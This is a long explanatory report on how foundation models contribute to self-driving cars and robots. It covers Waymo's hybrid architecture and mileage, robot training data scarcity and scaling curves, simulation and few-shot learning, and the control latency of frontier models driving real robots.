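1. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs a list of objects and their properties, along with vectors that carry details the list leaves out. This part is quick enough for split-second reactions.
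2. A driving VLM looks at the camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
3. A world decoder takes in the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map and generates paths for the car.
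4. A separate validation layer in the car checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also includes text prompts and the car's own history among the inputs, and shows the VLM producing written reasons as well as vectors. The VLM does not steer the car. Waymo calls its output "hints" and says that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning to drive alone.

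The vectors passed between the parts address the main weakness of modules, because the decoder can use information that no engineer thought to include in the list of objects, lanes and signs. The list addresses the weaknesses of a pure end-to-end network. Dolgov argues that people already know some of these concepts are correct. Roads have lanes and speed limits whatever a network learns, so including them does not restrict what the network can do.

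The list has three practical uses. The validation layer can check a path against it. It also reduces the computing needed for simulation, because a pixels-only driver needs a full set of synthetic camera images for every simulated mile, while a driver that also accepts lists of objects can train on those much of the time. And it makes driving easier to score, since a rule such as "stay a metre away from cyclists" is simple to apply if the system records where the cyclist is.

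Scoring and simulation matter because Waymo builds its driver, simulator and critic from the same foundation model. The driver runs in the car, the simulator generates traffic that reacts to the driver, and the critic looks for bad driving in simulated and real trips. Dolgov says they share a model because all three must account for how road users affect one another. The driver has to predict whether a cyclist will swing out, the simulator has to make a cyclist swing out believably, and the critic has to judge whether the car left her enough room.

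Waymo adapts the foundation model into a large "teacher" for each job. The teachers are too big to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo uses each one to train a smaller "student", a process called distillation. Dolgov told George in 2024 that training a huge model and distilling it gives much better results than training a small model directly.

Waymo then uses the three students to improve the driver in two loops. In the first, the driver learns in simulation by reinforcement learning, with the critic's judgments as rewards. In the second, the critic flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives as training examples, and the simulator tests the retrained driver before release. Dolgov says that copying recorded drivers would not be enough, because the car has to experience the consequences of its own choices.

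General models now help with simulation too. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive environments. Waymo's model can produce scenes such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge (Ars Technica, *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, 2026). This applies a foundation model directly to driving, and the model doesn't need to be fast or run in the car.

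### Rivals that want one network

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The companies say their systems can reason somewhat like people. Tesla uses only cameras, and some of Waymo's rivals say detailed maps are unnecessary. If they are right, newer companies could reach the road faster and more cheaply than Waymo did.

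Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. He also said that the best models still make things up, and that a car cannot go back and try again. Waymo had also compared models trained with and without each type of sensor and found that the car could see far better with cameras, lidar and radar together.

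Waymo published no numbers for either comparison, and it benefits if regulators accept its view. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of driving data. But Waymo's reasons are specific, and the people giving them know the other approach well because they built EMMA.

Some rivals are more like Waymo than the debate suggests. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, an open research model from late 2025, is built on a VLM. It takes in camera video and the car's recent motion, and outputs a written explanation and a path. Its inputs and outputs resemble those of Waymo's EMMA with reasoning.

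The rivals have also taken different approaches to removing the driver. Baidu, the Chinese search company, began selling rides in Wuhan and Chongqing with no staff in the car in August 2022, well before driving VLMs were common. Tesla opened its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Waymo argues that supervised driving is a "false summit", because a system matures only once it is solely responsible for the car. Tesla's approach tests that claim, and a large fleet of camera-only, end-to-end cars with no staff on board and a published safety record would be strong evidence against it.

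### Language models in simulated traffic

Academic researchers can test a language model's contribution more openly than the companies do, because they can share a simulator. The EMMA scores came from open-loop tests, in which the model predicts a path but never drives it. In a closed-loop test the model controls a simulated car, so if it drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb, it has to continue from there. *AutoMoT* (2026) points out that small deviations can add up over time and lead to quite different outcomes.

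Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark built on the CARLA driving simulator, measures how often the car completes its route successfully and gives a combined driving score. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reports clear benefits from language on this benchmark, but its evidence comes from comparisons between whole systems that differ in many ways.

*BLUE* (2026) examines when language helps driving. It takes two existing driving VLAs, SimLingo and CriticVLA, and sorts the benchmark's routes by whether using language made the driving better, worse or no different. It then adds a gate, trained on separate routes, so that the model uses language only when it is likely to help.

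Both versions of BLUE clearly beat the VLA they started from. The SimLingo version had a higher success rate and driving score than 26 other methods, even though it used only one front camera. Language therefore helps a car on some routes, but using it all the time has drawbacks. This fits Waymo's decision to use a VLM for hints but not for control.

BLUE's gate changes when the model uses language, not what it learned before, so BLUE does not measure the value of pretrained weights. Two other studies suggest that general pretraining needs a lot of adaptation before it helps. *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) performed worse when its developers skipped an early round of driving-specific training for the VLM, or froze the VLM's weights while training the rest. In *AppleVLM* (2026), fine-tuning two general VLMs on driving improved the car's driving in simulation.

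Simulated results may not carry over to real roads. All these systems drive in a simulator with far simpler traffic than San Francisco's, and none has Waymo's data or sensors. A VLM probably adds less on ordinary roads for a company that already has hundreds of thousands of hours of driving than it does for a university group.

### From one million miles to 271 million

Rider-only miles are miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the car. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports that the company passed one million in January 2023. Waymo counts 271.3 million through June 2026.

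| Date | Total rider-only miles | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 million | |
| June 2024 | 22 million | about 1.2 million |
| December 2025 | more than 170 million | about 8 million |
| June 2026 | 271 million | about 17 million |

In late October 2026 the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put the total above 300 million, according to Sina Auto's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026).

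The service has also spread. In August 2024 Waymo was driving in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. By March 2026 it was giving about 500,000 rides a week in ten cities, and on 1 September it reached 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In one week in October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five cities (Waymo, 2026).

Miles driven are an imperfect measure of how useful the service is. In California, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, its busiest month in the state, but its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car still has to handle the same traffic, so the miles remain good evidence that the car can drive itself.

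Waymo's mileage growth alone is not evidence that foundation models made expansion easier. If they had suddenly done so, growth might have sped up after Waymo introduced its new architecture in October 2024. Monthly mileage did rise enormously, but total mileage doubled about every four months before June 2024, every six months from then until the end of 2025, and every nine months in early 2026. Proportional growth nearly always slows as a fleet gets larger, so this slowdown does not show that the models failed to help.

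### How much is owed to foundation models

Collison asked Dolgov whether Waymo could have had a successful product in 2015 if its engineers had known what they know now. Dolgov said no, because breakthroughs since then had been critically important, mostly in AI but also in computing hardware. This is one insider's judgment, but it directly addresses what would have happened without progress elsewhere in AI.

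Most of the breakthroughs Dolgov describes came before vision-language models. Around 2012, convolutional neural networks, which look for the same patterns all over an image, greatly improved how well the car recognised objects in camera, lidar and radar data. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, arrived around 2017. Dolgov compares the movements of road users to sentences, because each step follows from the last but its meaning depends on everything around it. Transformers helped Waymo predict behaviour, plan paths and simulate traffic.

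Transformers began in language research, so their use in cars was a transfer from language to driving. Waymo adopted only the network design and trained it on its own data. It used no pretrained language model, and driving would have benefited from transformers even if nobody had built a chatbot.

Waymo then adopted a training recipe like the one used for language models. Waymo (2023) already described machine learning as the backbone of its driver, and by 2024 Dolgov was reporting that larger models trained on more driving data kept improving, as language models do. Waymo's use of large teacher models, distillation and reinforcement learning also closely parallels language modelling. Progress in foundation models has probably helped Waymo most through these methods, though the company developed some of them itself and has never measured how much it took from others.

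Weights borrowed from general-purpose models seem to have mattered least so far. Waymo had driven 22 million rider-only miles before it introduced the Waymo Foundation Model, which it described at the time as its next generation of AI. A vision-language model (VLM) now handles rare scenes that need general knowledge, such as a police officer's hand signals at a crash. Handling these scenes could decide whether a car can safely operate without a driver, so the VLM may be more valuable than its small share of the driving suggests. Waymo's accounts do not include a test of the same driving system with and without the VLM, so they do not show how much it adds.

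Some of the growth had nothing to do with models. Waymo had to build cars, pay for depots and staff, and get permission to operate. It has been expanding its fleet with a purpose-built vehicle, the Ojai, which it equips at a plant in Arizona. A larger fleet also improves the models, which makes it easier to put more cars on the road. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of people driving, but its cars' driverless miles now far exceed that data and help train the next version.

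Losing regulatory permission can also shrink the service without any change to the software. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered construction zones, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

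A driving VLM should help in construction zones, where the cones, signs and workers vary from site to site and the car has to recognise when a lane that looks open is closed. Hwang and colleagues had trained EMMA to detect whether the road ahead was temporarily blocked. The VLM may have misread these zones, recognised them too late, or produced a correct output that the rest of the system didn't use. Each problem would need a different fix, and a better general model would clearly help only with the first.

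## Whether robot data is the limit

A car can record training data whenever a person drives it, because its computer logs the steering and pedals along with the camera images. Waymo could therefore train EMMA on 203,117 hours of driving. When a person butters toast, a phone might film it, but no instrument logs the angles of the finger joints or how hard the knife presses.

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a document, and its output is also words, so any page of writing can serve as a training example without any special instrument. A robot has to output movement commands, and the internet has very few examples of those.

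### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Goldberg measures training data by how long a person would need to take it in. Reading and viewing the text and images behind a large vision-language model would take about 100,000 years without a break. If all of it were text, read at 250 words a minute, that would be about 13 trillion words. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings, which took a little less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

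Goldberg was arguing against technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who, according to The Robot Report, expect humanoids to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years. His arithmetic is correct, but the numbers he uses are open to dispute.

The collection rate is the easiest part of Goldberg's estimate to challenge. In November 2025, three months after the estimate, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the company was gathering more than 10,000 hours a week. That is about 59 years of recordings per year, which would cut the wait from 100,000 years to about 1,700. That is still far too long, but it is based on one company's rate, and collection can keep speeding up.

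Hours are also a poor unit for comparing text with robot data. An hour of reading at 250 words a minute covers 15,000 words. A robot that logs its joints 50 times a second produces 180,000 sets of readings in an hour, plus several streams of video, though each reading is nearly identical to the one before. Nobody knows how many hours of reading are as useful as an hour of robot data.

Pretrained weights and direct control may also greatly reduce how much of that data a robot needs. But more hours of the wrong kind of data add little. Ambi's 22 years of recordings come from machines that handle parcels, and even many more years of parcel data would not teach a robot to change a bandage.

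Roboticists disagree about how much to rely on data. Goldberg moderated a debate among six of them on whether the field's future would be written "in code or in data". Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

### What 1,000 robots could record in a year

Suppose a company runs 1,000 teleoperated robots for 250 days a year, with one operator per robot working an eight-hour shift that yields six usable hours of recording.

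1,000 robots × 250 days × 6 hours = 1.5 million hours

That is about 171 years of continuous recording. If an operator costs $30 an hour, wages come to $60 million a year, not counting robots, objects and rooms to work in.

Such a fleet would collect about 1.5 million hours of data in a year. That would be 30 times the robot data used to train LingBot-VLA 2.0, an open model from the Chinese company Robbyant, which *From Foundation to Application* (2026) puts at 50,000 hours from 20 kinds of robot. It would also be about three times the half a million hours used to train GEN-1, which Generalist announced in April 2026. Yet it would take about 580 such fleets to match Goldberg's 877 million hours in a year.

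| Training data | Date | Recorded on robots | Recorded from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2024 | about 10,000 hours | |
| LingBot-VLA | January 2026 | about 20,000 hours | |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | none in pretraining | more than 500,000 hours |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | July 2026 | 50,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| GR00T 2 (NVIDIA) | November 2026 | 23,500 hours | about 413,000 hours |
| Imagined fleet, one year | | 1.5 million hours | |

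The biggest collections contain little or no data from robots. Generalist pretrains on recordings from cheap devices that people wear while they work. This fits Goldberg's view that teleoperation is too slow to supply the data, but it suggests that companies have found a cheaper source than he allowed for.

### What more hours buy

In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (January 2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues pretrained versions of LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperated recordings and compared them on 25 real-robot tasks. Success rose steadily with more hours of data and showed no sign of levelling off at 20,000.

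The absolute numbers were low. On the full benchmark of 100 tasks and four kinds of two-armed robot, the best version succeeded 16.9% of the time, compared with 13.0% for π0.5. Counting partial progress, the best version completed about 35% of the work. Each model had first trained on 130 demonstrations of each task on the robot in question. The curve therefore shows that a robot learns more from demonstrations after more pretraining, but not how it would perform on a task that nobody had demonstrated.

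Wu, Lu and colleagues did find signs that LingBot-VLA does more than memorise. About half the basic movements in the tests were not among the 100 most common in the pretraining data. On eight of the tasks, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than π0.5 did with 130.

Generalist makes a stronger claim for GEN-0, which it pretrained on 270,000 hours. After fine-tuning on a given job, the model's error follows a power law:

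L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the task. L is the prediction error, or how far the model's predicted next movement is from the recorded one. A power law makes progress predictable, but it can require a lot of data. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

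A robot can have a tiny average prediction error and still fail at its task. For example, a robot putting a phone into its case could match the recorded person almost perfectly for 14 seconds but miss the moment when the phone has to click in. Generalist also tested real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching, and more pretraining raised success there too. But its best scores, up to 99%, came when it added more than 550 hours of recordings of the job itself.

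GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate with about an hour of robot data per task, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. These figures match the averages across the three tasks for which Generalist gives separate scores: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 also used new training methods, including reinforcement learning, so the extra hours of pretraining data do not account for the whole gain. The company says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

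Other groups have found the same upward trend. NVIDIA reports that its GR00T N1.7 model's average task completion more than doubled when first-person human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. That is an average relative gain of at least 17% each time the data doubles. Generalist, NVIDIA and the LingBot team each describe their finding as a first. These are not strict replications, because the data, robots and measures differ. All three groups also have models to promote. Still, it is unlikely that all three found a rising trend by luck.

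The curves for LingBot-VLA and for Generalist's tests of real-robot success cover tasks that the models trained on after pretraining. On a task that Generalist had completely withheld, larger models trained with more computing power had lower prediction error, but Generalist did not measure success on that task. There is no curve that relates hours of data to success on tasks with no demonstrations, so nobody can calculate how many hours a general household robot would need.

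### Learning from video of people

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, stacking cups and folding laundry. He does not expect software to recover exact hand movements from such video in the foreseeable future.

Newer systems try to do without exact positions. GR00T 2, which NVIDIA introduced on 9 November 2026, is a WAM, so it can learn to predict coming frames from video of people at work, which includes no commands. In another method, latent action pretraining, a network summarises the change between frames as one of a limited set of codes and learns to predict those codes. It needs robot commands only at the end, to learn what each code means for a particular arm. NVIDIA reports a 6.22% performance gain from pretraining this way on 181,000 unlabelled internet videos.

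Some robot data remains necessary under either method. According to *Ego-CEVR* (2026), this is because video filmed from a person's head has no matching view from the wrists, where many robots carry cameras, and no record of commands. Its model therefore trains in three stages. It first learns from human video to predict what happens next, then learns from demonstrations by real robots in many places how to align movements finely, and finally trains on a few demonstrations by the robot that will do the job.

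NVIDIA has published the largest test of human video so far. GR00T 2 used about 403,000 hours of video from a person's viewpoint, 10,000 hours of people using handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperated robots, according to 易 (2026), *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. In a controlled comparison, the model's progress score on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA increased the human video. A progress score usually gives credit for unfinished tasks, so the share completed was probably lower.

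This result seems more favorable to human video than the Toyota study, in which Lin and colleagues found that movement codes taken from video helped only when robot data was scarce. Lin and colleagues had 2,271 hours of human video, and NVIDIA had nearly 180 times as much. That gap may explain the different results, but so may the design, since the Toyota policies did not learn to predict video.

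GR00T 2 can also learn a specific job from human demonstrations. One robot, never teleoperated on the task, learned to lay filter paper in a laboratory funnel and wet it, and succeeded 65% of the time. Another arm learned to assemble a toy truck from recordings of people using handheld grippers and succeeded 60% of the time. Both robots still needed general recordings of their own movements, so NVIDIA still has to teleoperate a robot, though not on the specific job it is learning.

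Recordings of people can be better than teleoperation for teaching a robot to work quickly. Generalist points out that teleoperators usually feel nothing through the controls, have a poor view of the work and face signal delays, so they move slowly. A robot that copies them will be slow too. GEN-1 was pretrained on people working at normal speed and then improved through its own attempts. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds on identical boxes.

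Brooks's objection about touch still applies to ordinary video. Wearable devices and handheld grippers could carry force sensors, which would address the objection more directly than any amount of video.

### Practice in simulation

A simulated robot can fail a million times without breaking a plate, but simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong.

Suppose a gripper lifts a 300-gram cup by pressing on it from both sides with a force F. The cup stays up if

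2μF ≥ mg

Here mg is the cup's weight, about 2.9 newtons, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is higher for surfaces that grip better. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, a squeeze of about 3 newtons is enough, and a policy might learn to use 3.5. If the real cup is wet and μ is only 0.3, the robot needs 4.9 newtons, so the cup slips. Engineers can vary μ at random during training so that the policy squeezes harder, but a grip that holds any wet cup may crush a strawberry.

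Real contact is more complicated than this formula. Soft fingertips flatten where they press. A tilting object may rest on an edge and then on a face. Roughness too fine to see changes how an object slides. Goldberg says researchers agree that physically accurate simulation of handling objects is a "grand challenge".

Simulators are getting better at some of this. Docca describes how NVIDIA's training software, Isaac Lab, now connects to the open-source physics engine Newton, so it can model cables, cloth and hands with many interacting joints. One demonstration shows a strawberry deforming in a robot's grip. The company MicroAGI uses these tools to train an arm to swap Ethernet cables, starting from GR00T 2 and improving it by reinforcement learning. In one benchmark, the new software trained policies up to 2.5 times as fast as the old, but faster training would not help much if the simulated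 friction were wrong.

Simulation is safer to use as a supplement to real data. NVIDIA reports that policies trained on a few real demonstrations and a lot of simulated data succeeded 38% more often on average than policies trained on real data alone, even when there were 400 real demonstrations.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a use of simulation that depends much less on accurate physics. The company gave its August 2026 model a single demonstration recorded in a simulator, and a real robot then did the task, though the model had never trained on simulated data. The demonstration only had to show the model what to do, because the model had already learned about real contact in pretraining.

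### Learning from a few demonstrations

A shortage of data would matter much less if a robot needed only a few examples per task. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed.

| Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

Docca reports the result without demonstrations differently, using the more generous measure of how many tasks were completed at least once, which was 40 of 50. The two figures of 40 are easy to confuse.

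The 95% success rate in 易 followed about 30 minutes of fine-tuning on one RTX 5090 graphics card, using five demonstrations that together came to less than three minutes of robot data. Each demonstration lasted about half a minute, so the tasks were short, and at that success rate a robot would complete ten in a row only about 60% of the time. The tasks were new to that robot, but someone in the 403,000 hours of video may well have done something similar.

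A score like this depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the LingBot benchmark, NVIDIA's earlier GR00T N1.6 succeeded in only 7.3% of attempts after 130 demonstrations per task. GR00T 2 is certainly a better model, but a jump from 7% to 95% with five demonstrations per task instead of 130 would be hard to believe if the tasks were equally difficult. Running GR00T 2 on the LingBot benchmark would show how much of the gain comes from the model. Other groups should be able to do this, since NVIDIA planned to release the weights and code in December 2026.

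Generalist's GEN-1.5 learned ten short tasks, such as opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet, from even less data. The company placed one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the model's 30-second memory and changed none of its weights. The model succeeded 59% of the time. After ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. Generalist did not specifically train the model to learn from a demonstration in its memory, an ability that language models first showed on a broad scale with GPT-3. This is good evidence that the foundation-model recipe also works for movement.

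Google DeepMind says that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a version meant to run on the robot itself, adapts to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples. This differs from learning a new task, because every joint and camera may be in a different place. At half a minute each, 200 examples would take one operator less than two hours.

Once a robot has learned the steps, a general model can catch its mistakes. In NVIDIA's tests, GR00T 2 tried to assemble three kinds of toy 100 times each. Alone, it succeeded 71 to 84 times per toy. When a reasoning model planned the work, checked progress and called other tools after a dropped part, it succeeded 97 or 98 times. 智东西's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for sorting rubbish, in which Astra identifies the objects and marks where to act while GR00T 2 moves the arm. Although Jim Fan thinks language is the wrong base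 to build on, he concludes that robots need skills that are easy to teach by demonstration and easy for a reasoning model to direct.

### General models as robot engineers

A frontier model can also reduce the need for data by doing some of the engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Argon builds simulated scenes and diagnoses failed attempts. If a robot keeps dropping a wet cup, an engineer could have the model work out that the grip slipped and generate a hundred simulated kitchens with slippery cups. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab 3.0 lets coding agents set up training environments, and MicroAGI has automated building and calibrating its simulations. Fan told the Conference on Robot Learning that robotics research was no longer only for an elite.

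In August 2025, Anthropic's Project Fetch compared two randomly chosen teams of four, one with Claude and one without, as they worked with a robot dog in three phases. They first used the manufacturer's controller to make the dog fetch a beach ball. Then they connected a laptop to its camera and lidar and wrote a program to steer it. Finally, they tried to make the dog find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six.

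Anthropic found that Claude helped most with connecting to the hardware. Some of the instructions online were wrong, and the team without Claude gave up on the easiest method until the organisers gave it a hint. That team then wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude, although the program showed the driver only occasional still pictures. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

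In June 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 do five of the software tasks alone, in three separate runs. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 took 12 minutes and 7 seconds on average. The fastest human team, four people using the older Claude Opus 4.1, had taken 264 minutes, about 22 times as long.

The speed-up is too large to be an accident, but the test was narrow. It used only one type of robot, and the human teams were small and inexperienced. The model was consistent across three runs of the same tasks, but this doesn't show that it would be as fast with a different robot. An experienced roboticist would also have beaten the human teams. One Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot dog to fetch the ball autonomously, which neither team nor Opus 4.7 managed.

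Anthropic did not test the hardest engineering either. The dog could already walk, and Anthropic did not ask Claude to write the policy that drives its motors, train a robot from demonstrations or design a new robot. The company says it had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so the gain is a fairly pure case of transfer from general progress, though only to writing software.

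How much that speeds up a robot project depends on the rest of the work. Suppose a company needs nine months to collect demonstrations and then three months to write software. Writing the software in a twentieth of the time would shorten the project from 12 months to a little over nine. Halving the number of demonstrations instead would shorten it to seven and a half. Faster coding would help more if the agents also built simulations good enough to replace some of the demonstrations. For a job that depends on friction, those simulations would still need measurements from real objects.

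## Whether large models can react fast enough

A robot trained on plenty of data can still drop a cup because it corrects its grip too late. Control frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), is the number of new commands a machine issues per second. The frequency it needs depends on how quickly a mistake gets worse.

| Job | Typical rate | Time between corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a walking humanoid upright | 200–1,000 Hz | 1–5 milliseconds |
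| Stopping an object from slipping out of a gripper | 20–100 Hz | 10–50 milliseconds |
| Pulsing a car's anti-lock brakes | 10–20 Hz | 50–100 milliseconds |
| Choosing a new path for a car or drone | about 10 Hz | about 100 milliseconds |

The range for gripping comes from *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026), a column on the Chinese site DoNews that gives no source for it. The range is plausible, since Johansson's experiments in the 1980s showed that people tighten their grip about 70 milliseconds after an object starts to slip.

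A controller could send 100 commands a second and still react slowly if it computes all of them from a picture taken a second ago. In an emergency, the important measure is the delay between an event and the first command that responds to it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour) when a stationary lorry comes into view 70 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car covers 3 metres before it starts to brake. With a delay of 1 second, it covers 30 metres. If the brakes take 7 metres per second off its speed every second, it then needs another 64 metres to stop:

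30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64

The car with the short delay stops about 3 metres from the lorry. The other car hits the lorry at about 18 metres per second, or 41 miles an hour.

A slipping object leaves even less time. Take again the wet 300-gram cup with a friction coefficient of 0.3, in a gripper that squeezes with 3.5 newtons when it needs 4.9. The cup slides down with an acceleration of

a = g − 2μF/m = 9.8 − (2 × 0.3 × 3.5)/0.3 = 2.8 m/s²

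A cup slipping from a robot's fingers with constant acceleration a slides ½at² in t seconds. A controller that checks the grip 50 times a second can tighten it before the cup has moved a millimetre. If the controller decides only once a second, and the cup leaves the fingers after sliding 4 centimetres, which takes 0.17 seconds, the controller saves the cup only when the slip begins in the last 0.17 seconds before a decision. That is about one slip in six, even if deciding takes no time.

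Tightening a robot's grip on a slipping cup doesn't require any knowledge of cups. A few lines of ordinary software can do it if the fingers can detect the slip. The robot needs a large model for other tasks, such as working out which cup to pick up.

### How long frontier models take

*VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot. Astra first wrote a program that sends the arms a new target position 30 times a second and enforces safety stops. It then planned movements lasting 1 to 3 seconds, looking at new pictures after each one before planning the next. The time between decisions was longer than the movements themselves because the robot also had to wait for Astra's answers to arrive over the internet.

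Astra put a square on a peg in one of five attempts, both with and without demonstrations, and never sorted a set of items into their containers. In one attempt the square pushed the peg out of place, and Astra detected this and reached further. The peg stayed still while Astra responded, so its slowness did no harm.

Zhou and colleagues found that Astra averaged 7.8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated tabletop benchmark, and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo. Astra took about nine times as long as a family of trained policies on LIBERO-Plus and more than ten times as long on RoboDojo, although the set-ups were not identical. On a real robot, some attempts took about 20 minutes.

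GPT-6-Astra spends most of each attempt computing. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the RoboDojo benchmark's step limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement per attempt, while Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes. The simulator pauses while the model computes, so the benchmark does not penalise the delay. In the paper's tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run computing, and a single attempt at handling an object took over an hour.

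The DoNews column says Claude Fable 5.2 makes one or two decisions a second, again without citing a source. All the published timings for Astra are much slower.

### What happens between one picture and the next

EBench also pauses while Astra computes, so its results show the effect of a different delay, the time the robot spends carrying out a command while Astra receives no new pictures. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* analyses the recordings of all 510 attempts. Astra's median command ran for 48 simulator steps, or 1.6 seconds, while π0.5 computed new movements every second and the WAM InternW0-Δ every third of a second.

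In one attempt at placing three bottles of detergent, Astra placed the first within 11 commands. The next command moved the arm towards the second bottle over 100 steps, which took more than three seconds, and the bottle fell during that movement. Astra spent its remaining 92 commands trying to pick up that bottle and then the third, which slipped while the arm was carrying it. Time ran out with two bottles in place. A bottle tipped over or fell in 19 of the 20 attempts at this task, although Astra still completed 11 of them.

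Astra also has trouble with two-handed tasks because it can coordinate the arms only between commands. It failed 90% of the time on a task that involves passing a cup from one hand to the other. In one recorded failure, the supporting hand withdrew too early and the cup fell off the table.

The long gaps do not explain every dropped object. InternW0-Δ computes new movements three times as often as π0.5 but lost its grip about equally often (0.72 times per 1,000 steps of holding an object, compared with 0.63). Astra's rate was about 2.2, but much of that came from deliberate small lifts to test a grasp. Without those tests, it was between 0.87 and 1.00. The trained policies have probably also learned from their demonstrations how to approach a bottle without knocking it over, which Astra could not learn in time just by looking.

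### Working around the delay

A policy that needs 0.1 seconds to compute cannot produce 30 separate commands a second, but it can compute a one-second "action chunk" of 30 commands from a single picture. By the last command, the robot is acting on information about 1.1 seconds old. If it is placing a cup on a plate and someone moves the plate during that second, it puts the cup down where the plate used to be. Developers reduce the problem by discarding the end of each chunk. In EBench, π0.5 predicts 50 steps and recomputes after 30, while InternW0-Δ predicts 32 and recomputes after 10.

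Frontier models face the same trade-off, and their tokens also cost money. In the joint team's tests on RoboDojo, Astra succeeded 15.56% of the time when it issued one movement per decision. Issuing four at a time cut its token use by 83%, but its success rate fell to 11.39%. When Astra could choose between one and four, it succeeded 20.00% of the time and used less than half as many tokens as it did with one movement per decision. This suggests that a robot can sometimes move safely without looking, such as while crossing empty space, and that Astra can often tell when.

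With plain action chunks, a robot either stops between chunks or starts a new one that may not fit its current movement. If the old chunk was taking the arm around the left of a vase and the new one goes around the right, an abrupt switch could make the arm hit the vase. In 2025, Physical Intelligence published a remedy called real-time chunking for policies that use flow matching.

1. While the robot carries out the current chunk, the policy starts computing the next one from a fresh picture.
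2. The method estimates how many commands the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and copies those commands unchanged into the start of the new chunk.
3. Flow matching fills in the rest so that it continues smoothly from the copied part.
4. The robot moves to the new chunk without stopping.

The robot no longer pauses, but it still can't respond to anything that happens while the policy is computing. The computation must also finish before the current chunk runs out. A one-second chunk can easily cover a delay of 0.1 seconds, but not one of several seconds.

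Some robots pair a slow planner with a fast controller. In Figure's original Helix, a VLM processes the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a vector to a much smaller network, which combines it with the latest camera images to set the joints 200 times a second. Helix 02 adds the balance network, which runs 1,000 times a second. NVIDIA's first GR00T model, N1, similarly runs a VLM 10 times a second and an action network 120 times a second. The DoNews column describes a version from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot in which the slow part updates once or twice a second and the fast part makes small corrections in between.

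The fast network can follow a moving plate or steady a reach, but it has only the skills its makers trained into it, so the shortage of robot data still limits it. It also keeps following the old plan until the slow part sends a new one.

A frontier model can serve as the planner. On the G1 humanoid, Astra sent commands to existing controllers that handled balance and joint movement. These controllers kept the robot upright while Astra computed. Astra completed a pick-and-drop task in two of three attempts and a turning-and-walking task in all three.

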